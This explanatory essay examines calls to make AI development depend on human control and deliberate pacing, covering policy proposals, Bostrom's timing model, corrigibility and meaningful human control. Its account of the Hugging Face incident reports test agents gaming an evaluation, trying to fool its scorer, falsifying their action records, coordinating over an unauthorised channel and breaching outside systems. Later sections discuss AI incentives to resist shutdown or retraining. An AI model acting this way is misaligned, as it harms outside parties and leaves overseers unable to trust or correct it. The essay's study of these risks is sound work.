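# Should AI Development Depend on Human Control? Strict Conditions, Deliberate Pacing and the Limits of Acting Alone

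## How the argument about control and pace arose

In autumn 2026 the heads of several leading AI developers called for limits on their own work. Their statements combined two ideas, the control condition and pacing. The control condition is the rule that nobody should build an AI system unless people can keep control of it. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. The two are compatible, but a firm could satisfy one without the other. It could slow down and still build something it cannot control, or meet the control condition at full speed if its safety work were good enough.

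Both ideas concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They also concern superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

### How developers build and test a frontier model

Development starts with pre-training. The developer feeds text from books, code and web pages to a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network predicts well what comes next. A run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a firm that wants more time can delay the start. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed its next run to January.

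After pre-training, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, such as repairing software, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the higher scores. Nobody specifies that behaviour in advance, and the grader evaluates only part of what happened, so a model can score well in a way its developers never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an old example from a boat-racing game, in which a program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

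Developers test models during and after training. In many evaluations the model works as an agent, which means it issues commands to a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for days. The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting the outside world. In some evaluations, developers leave out safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out what the model can do without them.

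Release is the last step, and some models never leave the firm. A developer may offer a model as a service, with filters and monitoring, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. The timing of release matters for any rule about pace, because a model can do harm, or help build its successor, before the public has heard of it.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Human control is people's lasting ability to understand, direct, correct and stop AI systems, though its exact content is in dispute. Loss of control means that people no longer have that ability. It could affect one system for a few days, or it could be permanent, which worries safety researchers most. A badly aligned system may stay under control if someone notices the problem in time and can switch it off. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*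 reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system might escape control if it went far beyond human understanding.

Recursive self-improvement refers to AI systems speeding up, to varying degrees, the development of their more capable successors. Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that Claude accounted for over 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. This figure does not measure Claude's share of the research, since people may still choose what to build and check the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The fear is that capabilities would then grow faster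 than anyone could test them, with fewer people in a position to notice a mistake.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed events from the agents' messages and chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

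The trouble began in training, about two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, although OpenAI had given these agents no means of communicating. Before the end of the month agents had also reached the internet, and an internal team had seen instances of both the messaging and the internet access. On 4 July heavy agent traffic brought the service down. The security team closed one hole and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response did not realize that agents had been using it as a message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

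On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments. ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, measures skill at attacking software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Many had tasks with no solution. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's designers that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the specified way.

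The agents rarely gave up. On the evening of 8 July, one that was stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could read it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

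Most of the activity on the board was an attempt to cheat. Within hours the agents had a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test did not have one and they could have passed by submitting the flags. They divided the work among themselves, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group. They also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small trials.

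The agents targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might store other runs of the test and clues about the scoring. On 10 July they obtained working credentials, on 11 July they gained access to its servers, and by the next morning they had spread through much of its infrastructure and reached private data. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period took part. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task and probably unauthorised. A few refused, including one that concluded the attack was "clearly unethical".

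The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary motive, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. Nobody had told the agents to attack anything outside the test, and in both accounts the aim of getting a passing score is enough to explain what they did.

OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had detected and disclosed it. Early on 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research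 systems, where they eventually gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. A security alert there on 19 July prompted an investigation, which uncovered the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

Ordinary precautions might have helped. OpenAI had software that scans chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company reports that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own software in hindsight, after its investigators tuned the monitors to this kind of behaviour.

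The outside inquiry has limits too. Its scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, the investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so the outline of events is fairly secure, but their interpretation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

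OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and wrote that it would pace capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up.

### From the 2023 letter to November 2026

The demand for a slowdown is older than the incident. Its main steps were these:

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
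- October 2025: Signatories of a statement from the same institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.
- July 2026: Employees of AI companies added a letter of their own.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei wrote in an essay that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted by Raj (2026), in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*.
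- 13 September 2026: Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that AI outside human control was "not worth pursuing" and, in the same post, welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’*.
- 30 November 2026: Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
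- 30 November 2026: Amodei asked in a second essay for the US government to have the power to halt development of a model temporarily.
- 30 November 2026: Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the news site Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", a remark that appears in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

Much of the later debate was already present in 2023. The signatories of the pause letter, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered all the key actors. They wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the labs were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. No leading developer adopted the pause, and Musk launched an AI company that year.

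By 2026, the pleas were coming from AI companies themselves. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made them on the same day, 30 November. They also noted that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought a voluntary accord but no new law. Ya Libnan reprinted their column as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

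### Four questions in one debate

Calls to keep AI under control or slow its development leave open what a developer must show, who judges whether it has done so, what must stop if it has not, and whom the rule binds. People who agree on one of these questions often disagree on another.

In Suleyman's remark, alignment is what has to be shown. For OpenAI that would not be enough. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing a first capability threshold to focus on monitorability. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability beyond which development requires further safeguards. Monitorability is how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing and why, so a model might behave well in every test and still lack it.

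A developer judging its own systems knows them best, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. OpenAI invited the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face incident, and they worked within a scope it had agreed to. Amodei would go further by giving outside examiners, called embedded evaluators, lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems, and by letting the government block a model.

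Public discussion tends to focus on release, so the question of what stops is easily overlooked. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was never meant for release and did its damage during a test, so a rule that covered only release would not have applied to it. Depending on the risk, a rule might have to cover training, testing or a firm's use of a model in its own research.

The last question divides people who otherwise share the worry. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford to follow and small ones cannot. VandeHei and Allen replied, in the text Ya Libnan carried, that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks has a point about fixed costs, but exempting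 small developers altogether would not reduce that risk.

The measures discussed here are of four kinds. A ban forbids an activity and sets no date for resuming it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for one, although its signatories named conditions for lifting it. A pause stops a defined activity for a time, as when OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. A conditional permission lets work continue only after the developer has met a test, as OpenAI's proposed thresholds would. A slower pace lets work continue but spreads it over a longer period. Business Standard reported that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on more capable successors.

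The control condition formally permits AI development by anyone who meets it. In practice, it could work as a ban if developers have no accepted way to show that they meet it, or as no restriction at all if each developer may decide for itself that it does.

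## The claim that AI should not be built without human control

The control condition has no agreed wording. Its supporters apply it to different systems and would lift it on different evidence.

### The main formulations

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this claim. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, traces the gravest risks to systems that combine three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (competence in many fields) and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He wants governments to block the development of such systems, above all superintelligence. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three properties. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but can only drive.

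He would rely mainly on legal caps on computation. No model could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, which was more than anyone had used for a model by March 2025, or run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. Chipmakers could help enforce the caps with chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. Developers of systems with all three properties would also have to pay for any harm, even without fault, unless they had made a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. For the most capable systems, regulators would require guarantees of safety and control before development began.

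Aguirre acknowledges that the caps would weaken with time. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed that trend, then after two and a half years the caps would allow systems that once needed ten times as much computation.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement does not specify how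 to measure consensus or public support, or who would lift the prohibition. Its supporters also disagree on whether it is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same announcement that experts "want to ban it".

A few weeks later, Mustafa Suleyman set out Microsoft's version in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which announced a research team that would build very capable systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with limits on their autonomy. He wrote that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how one could guarantee its safety. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises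 to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft was prepared to give up some capability for the sake of control. In December, Suleyman told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025) that "until we can prove that it will remain safe", Microsoft would not go on developing a system that might escape its makers' control. He called this "kind of a novel position in the industry".

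His test has since shifted. In January 2026 he argued that containment, the ability to set and enforce limits on a system, has to come before alignment. He considered alignment without such limits little more than "asking nicely", as NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reported. His remark of 30 November, that developers should not build what they cannot align, mentions only alignment, which would not be enough by his January standard. He may simply have used the word loosely in an interview, but taken literally, the remark would allow a developer to build a well-behaved system that nobody could stop.

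Satya Nadella's post of 13 September 2026 applied to "any pursuit of superintelligence". In the long extracts in Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, he required that AI be both "helping humanity and under human control", and he described deliberate pacing as "needed to get alignment right as the design goal". He therefore treats pacing as a way of meeting the condition. He did not say what Microsoft would do if the slower pace failed to produce alignment, and his phrase "not worth pursuing" is more a judgement of value than a commitment to stop. OpenAI was firmer in November, when it wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control.

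| Version | What it covers | What lifts the bar | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, March 2025 | Superintelligence, and AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Guarantees of safety and control; for superintelligence, a later decision by humanity as a whole | Governments, through law and international agreement |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support | Names no body; scientists and the public must both agree |
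| Suleyman's essay and pledge, November and December 2025 | Microsoft's own systems, if they might escape control | Proof that the system will remain safe | Microsoft, in effect |
| Nadella's post, September 2026 | Any pursuit of superintelligence | Benefit to humanity and human control | Names no body, but rules out "a handful of entities" |
| Suleyman's remark, November 2026 | Any model that its developer cannot align | Alignment | Apparently each developer |

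Two versions of the claim that both cover "superintelligence" may not cover the same systems. In the institute's announcement, the word means AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble, reprinted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to *essentially all* such tasks. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the industry uses the word to mean a system better than all humans combined, at everything. A developer who promised not to build superintelligence in Suleyman's sense could still build many systems that the Statement would forbid.

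### Whether people could undo a loss of control

Societies usually let people try new technology and correct mistakes afterwards. Supporters of a strict condition argue that this approach fails if a mistake is permanent. Aguirre adds that problems start before release, because a developer that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others may leak or steal it. He therefore thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe.

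The Hugging Face incident supports Aguirre on timing, because the agents did their damage during a test. It is weaker evidence that a loss of control would be permanent, since the companies shut the agents out within days. The argument for permanence is based on reasoning about much more capable systems. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster, and writes that a person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory which holds roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the controlled system has ways to vary.

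Aguirre concludes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". In a note, he concedes that the formal results are less thorough than this wording suggests, and that systems built by very different methods might have provable safety properties. The fern analogy is also a stronger argument against detailed direction than against simple limits. People who cannot follow what a system is doing may still be able to restrict what it can reach, or cut its power, if the system cannot get around the restriction. Nobody knows whether such limits would hold against a system far more capable than the people guarding it.

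If Aguirre is right, requiring human control would permanently ban the kind of superintelligence developers now pursue. He accepts this for the foreseeable future. In the longer term, he would let humanity choose to build a controllable general AI, or even to let machines run the world, after a worldwide discussion and with much better science. He therefore does not treat control as an absolute requirement. He objects above all to a few companies making the choice by default.

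The irreversibility of a decision does not determine how long to wait before making it. A delay helps only if people use it to make the system safer or to learn how dangerous it is. Otherwise they face the same choice later with no better information.

### Who has to prove safety, and how much proof is enough

Suleyman's December pledge places the burden of proof on the builder, whereas in most disputes about a new product, critics have to show that it does harm before anyone stops it. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official who signed the Statement, likewise argued that developers and their funders must not unleash the technology until they "know" that it cannot escape human control.

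There are good reasons for this, since the developer holds most of the evidence and also creates the risk. Russell pointed out that developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. Other industries already work this way. Aguirre cites aircraft and medicines, which need a regulator's approval. Suleyman has compared AI developers with carmakers that have to answer for defective vehicles, as Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’* reported in September 2026.

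These precedents justify the burden of proof, but they do not support a demand for certainty. Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects after trials on a limited number of people, and cars are recalled after they have been sold. For a system that might escape for good, there may be no equivalent of a small trial, and a recall would come too late. That is a fair reason to ask for more proof than in medicine. But Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", as The News International quotes him, and this is true of any technology. No developer will ever qualify if Suleyman's "prove" means certainty, so a workable condition requires somebody to name an acceptable level of risk.

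Someone also has to check the proof. Suleyman asked in his essay, "And who makes that assessment?", but did not answer. Under his pledge, Microsoft would judge its own evidence. By September 2026, he was calling on developers to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", in an interview that coincided with the release of Microsoft's code of conduct for its models (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). Disclosure would let outsiders contradict a developer but would not give them the power to stop it.

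### Risk without consent

Someone in a country without an AI industry cannot opt out of the consequences if a superintelligence escapes control. When his institute published the Statement, Aguirre said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, adds that unless there is a global consensus behind superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but only some will share the gains.

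In the institute's US poll, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present, unregulated course. Tegmark concluded from the last figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because a person may want some regulation and still want the United States to develop it first. The poll also covered only one country, and the institute was campaigning for the prohibition. The poll is reasonable evidence that most Americans favour caution, but it does not show what humanity would consent to.

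Requiring everyone's consent would in any case rule out every policy, including a prohibition, since people who hope for a cure have not agreed to wait. The Statement avoids this difficulty by asking for strong public support rather than unanimity. It also requires scientific consensus separately, so public enthusiasm would not be enough to allow a system that scientists thought uncontrollable.

The argument from consent is therefore stronger on who should decide than on what they should decide. An older model of the same problem gives another reason not to leave the choice to developers. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder warns that any such estimate is "necessarily very speculative".

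### The cost of waiting

The main objection to a strict condition is that people will also die if development waits. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human ends might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term superintelligence, makes this case at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a person who declines to play is safe. He prefers the comparison with a heart patient considering a risky operation, who is also in danger without it.

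He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who are alive today. Suppose that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the risk that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching at once gives them an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than the 40 years they would have if it were never launched, as long as the risk is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years success would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be about 33%.

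A developer can also wait while safety work continues, however, so the choice is not only between launching now and never launching. In an example with invented figures, each year of delay removes 2% of the remaining benefits, and a catastrophe counts as zero. The value of launching in a given year is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the benefits left, so it changes from year to year.

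| Delay | Risk of catastrophe | Benefits left | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 0.80 |
| One year | 15% | 98% | 0.833 |
| Two years | 14% | 96.04% | 0.826 |

The first year of waiting is worth it because the risk falls by five percentage points, but in the second year it falls by only one, which does not make up for the lost benefits. Supporters of pacing, supporters of the control condition and people who simply weigh the risks against the benefits would therefore all wait for the first year but disagree about the second. A developer facing a 14% risk of catastrophe does not have control in any ordinary sense, so under a strict condition it would keep waiting for as long as the risk stayed near that level.

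Bostrom's own model works in the same way, with deaths as the cost of delay. Rearranging his formula gives a simple rule. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year, r is about 0.29 and the rule says to launch at a risk of roughly 8%, after a little over three years. If it falls by only a fifteenth each year, the acceptable risk rises to about 26%, so a developer facing a 20% risk should not wait at all. Slow progress thus argues for haste in this model, since waiting buys so little. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the work is soon done.

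One input biases the model towards haste. The 2.5% comes from assuming that every living person has the same constant chance of dying. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are not yet old. With that figure in the same formula, the acceptable risk in the first case drops from about 8% to about 2%, and the best delay grows from just over three years to about seven and a half. Bostrom's basic point still holds, though his typical delays would be longer.

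He also considers when a pause would do the most good. He expects a burst of safety progress once a system of this kind exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to speed up their work. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, perhaps for months or a few years. This conflicts directly with Aguirre's advice not to build first and judge later. Bostrom's plan depends on people being able to study the finished system without losing control of it, which is hard to take for granted after the Hugging Face incident.

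### What a defender of the condition answers

In the example, waiting a second year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk to 13% instead of 14%, since the expected value would then be 0.836. No existing test can measure the risk of catastrophe that finely. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, he assumes that they usually cannot tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk but are better at identifying "clearly terrible" systems. Suleyman distrusts such figures altogether. When Herrera asked him about an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity, he called it "not really a helpful frame".

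Not knowing the inputs is also a problem for the case for waiting, since someone who waits is betting that the delay will reduce the risk by enough. Still, while the inputs are unknown, the calculation cannot justify launching with any confidence, and a developer that wants to launch has a good deal of room to pick favourable figures. A fixed rule leaves less room for this.

A defender can also dispute what the calculation counts. The example treats a catastrophe only as an absence of benefits. If it counted as a loss as large as the benefits, launching after two years would be worth slightly more (0.686) than launching after one (0.683). People who care about future generations will think the loss is even larger, because extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom leaves those people out of this paper, but notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays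 could be best if they are counted. In the note to his online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

These caveats did not satisfy Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead* reads Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading is partly fair, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to reach the capability sooner than would happen by default. But Bostrom also writes that the analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

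People may lose less from delay than Bostrom assumes if they can have many of the benefits without superintelligence. Aguirre and Suleyman both argue this. Suleyman's example is a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a medical journal's diagnostic puzzles, against about 20% for human doctors. Microsoft produced this result itself, and it doesn't show that such a system could reverse ageing, which supplies most of the gain in Bostrom's model. Still, Bostrom agrees with the general point, writing that effective anti-ageing treatments from narrower AI or ordinary research could push the best launch date back considerably.

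Bostrom raises a further objection that the defenders cannot yet answer well. He grants that a rule permitting development only when it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough. Without precise criteria, a temporary bar may become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who balks at cold water, with people saying "not today" each time a launch date arrives. Aguirre would accept a permanent bar if control proved impossible. Suleyman and Nadella, whose company is trying to build a superintelligence, presumably want a condition that developers can meet. They would then have to say how much remaining risk is compatible with human control. Naming a figure would mean weighing risks against benefits, as Bostrom does, though probably with a much lower limit on risk.

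## What human control would have to mean

A developer cannot say what risk of losing control is acceptable until it has decided what control means. The word covers at least four abilities: to stop a system, to correct it, to understand it well enough to direct it, and, for society as a whole, to keep deciding what AI should do. People can have some of these abilities without the others, as when a factory owner can cut the power to a machine that nobody there knows how to repair.

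### Stopping and correcting a system

An off switch is only useful to someone who knows when to press it and can reach every copy of the system. OpenAI presumably could have shut down its agents during the attack on Hugging Face, but for more than a week nobody at OpenAI knew the agents were attacking another company.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the agents in that episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He thinks they differed mainly in that they did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He also warns that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds, since very capable systems might be better than people at hacking and persuasion.

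Shutting a system down means losing its benefits, so developers also want to be able to repair it, usually by training it further. A system that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent both shutdown and retraining, because it will achieve less of almost any goal once someone has switched it off or given it a different one.

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong named this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the reasons it might have to resist. They say it should tolerate being altered or switched off, and preferably help. It should not deceive or manipulate its makers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It should also preserve its makers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

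It is difficult to design an AI that will reliably let people shut it down. Suppose that an AI expects 100 points for finishing its work and none if someone presses its shutdown button. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If its designers award 150 points for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to frighten people into pressing it. The designers could instead give the AI 100 points either way, an approach known as utility indifference. Soares and colleagues found that this removes the AI's motive to resist shutdown without giving it a motive to cooperate. An indifferent AI has no reason to fix a broken button, or to include one in the next system it builds. The researchers found no design that met all their requirements.

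Today's frontier models have no explicit points total of this kind, and developers can train them to accept correction habitually. The example is therefore less directly relevant to them, but the worry remains. Christiano reports that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Training against resistance to correction might likewise teach a model to hide its resistance.

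### When an AI has a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) offers a different approach, in which the AI accepts being switched off because it is unsure what people want. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the AI off. Its only objective is the action's value to the person, which it does not know for certain.

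Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The options then compare as follows:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer, who allows the action only if it is good, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- Deferring to an overseer who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6.

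The AI therefore does best by leaving the decision to the person, even if the person makes mistakes. With these figures, the person would have to be wrong about 43% of the time before the AI did just as well by switching itself off.

The result changes as the AI becomes more confident.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect overseer | Defer to an overseer who errs 10% of the time |
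|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Above about 95% confidence, acting at once becomes slightly better than deferring to the fallible overseer. An AI that is certain of the +10 gets 10 by acting and only 9 by deferring, because the overseer will wrongly block one good action in ten, so it no longer has a reason to defer. A better overseer raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. With an error rate of 1%, the threshold is about 99.5%.

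This does harm when the AI is overconfident. If it is certain but the true probability is 60%, it will act, with an expected value of −2, when asking would have produced 4.6. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) similarly describes cases where a mistake in the AI's model of human wishes removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The more capable an AI is compared with its overseers, the more often it may be right to trust its own judgement, but the harder it is for people to notice when it is wrong.

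The game also assumes that the AI wants what the person wants, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to get a passing score. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for acting, whatever the action is worth to people. If a perfect overseer would block the action 40% of the time, deferring earns the AI only 6 points on average, so it will act without asking. Uncertainty about human wishes makes an AI defer only if it is already trying to satisfy them.

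### Understanding a system well enough to direct it

People who can stop and retrain a system may still have little say in what it does from one moment to the next. This problem came up early in the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase soon entered the United Nations talks on such weapons in Geneva. The group included the word "meaningful" because a soldier who presses a button every time a light comes on is involved in the attack without making any decision about it.

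The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. They adapted this into two conditions for machines:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. A weapon that keeps firing at soldiers who are surrendering fails this condition if its commander has every reason to spare them.
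- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand their own moral responsibility for it. A commander fails to provide this if nobody has told them that the weapon mistakes farm tools for rifles.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, so a largely automatic system can be under meaningful control. Having a person involved at every step does not guarantee such control.

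In the Hugging Face incident, many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. This fails the tracking condition, because they registered a relevant reason without responding to it. Whether the incident meets the tracing condition is also doubtful, because the people who restarted the experiments did not know that the agents had been communicating. The case is still fairly easy, since everyone at OpenAI would presumably have wanted the agents to stop. When a user, a developer and the public want different things, the tracking condition requires someone to decide whose reasons count.

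Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. It covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

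The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The effect can be large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

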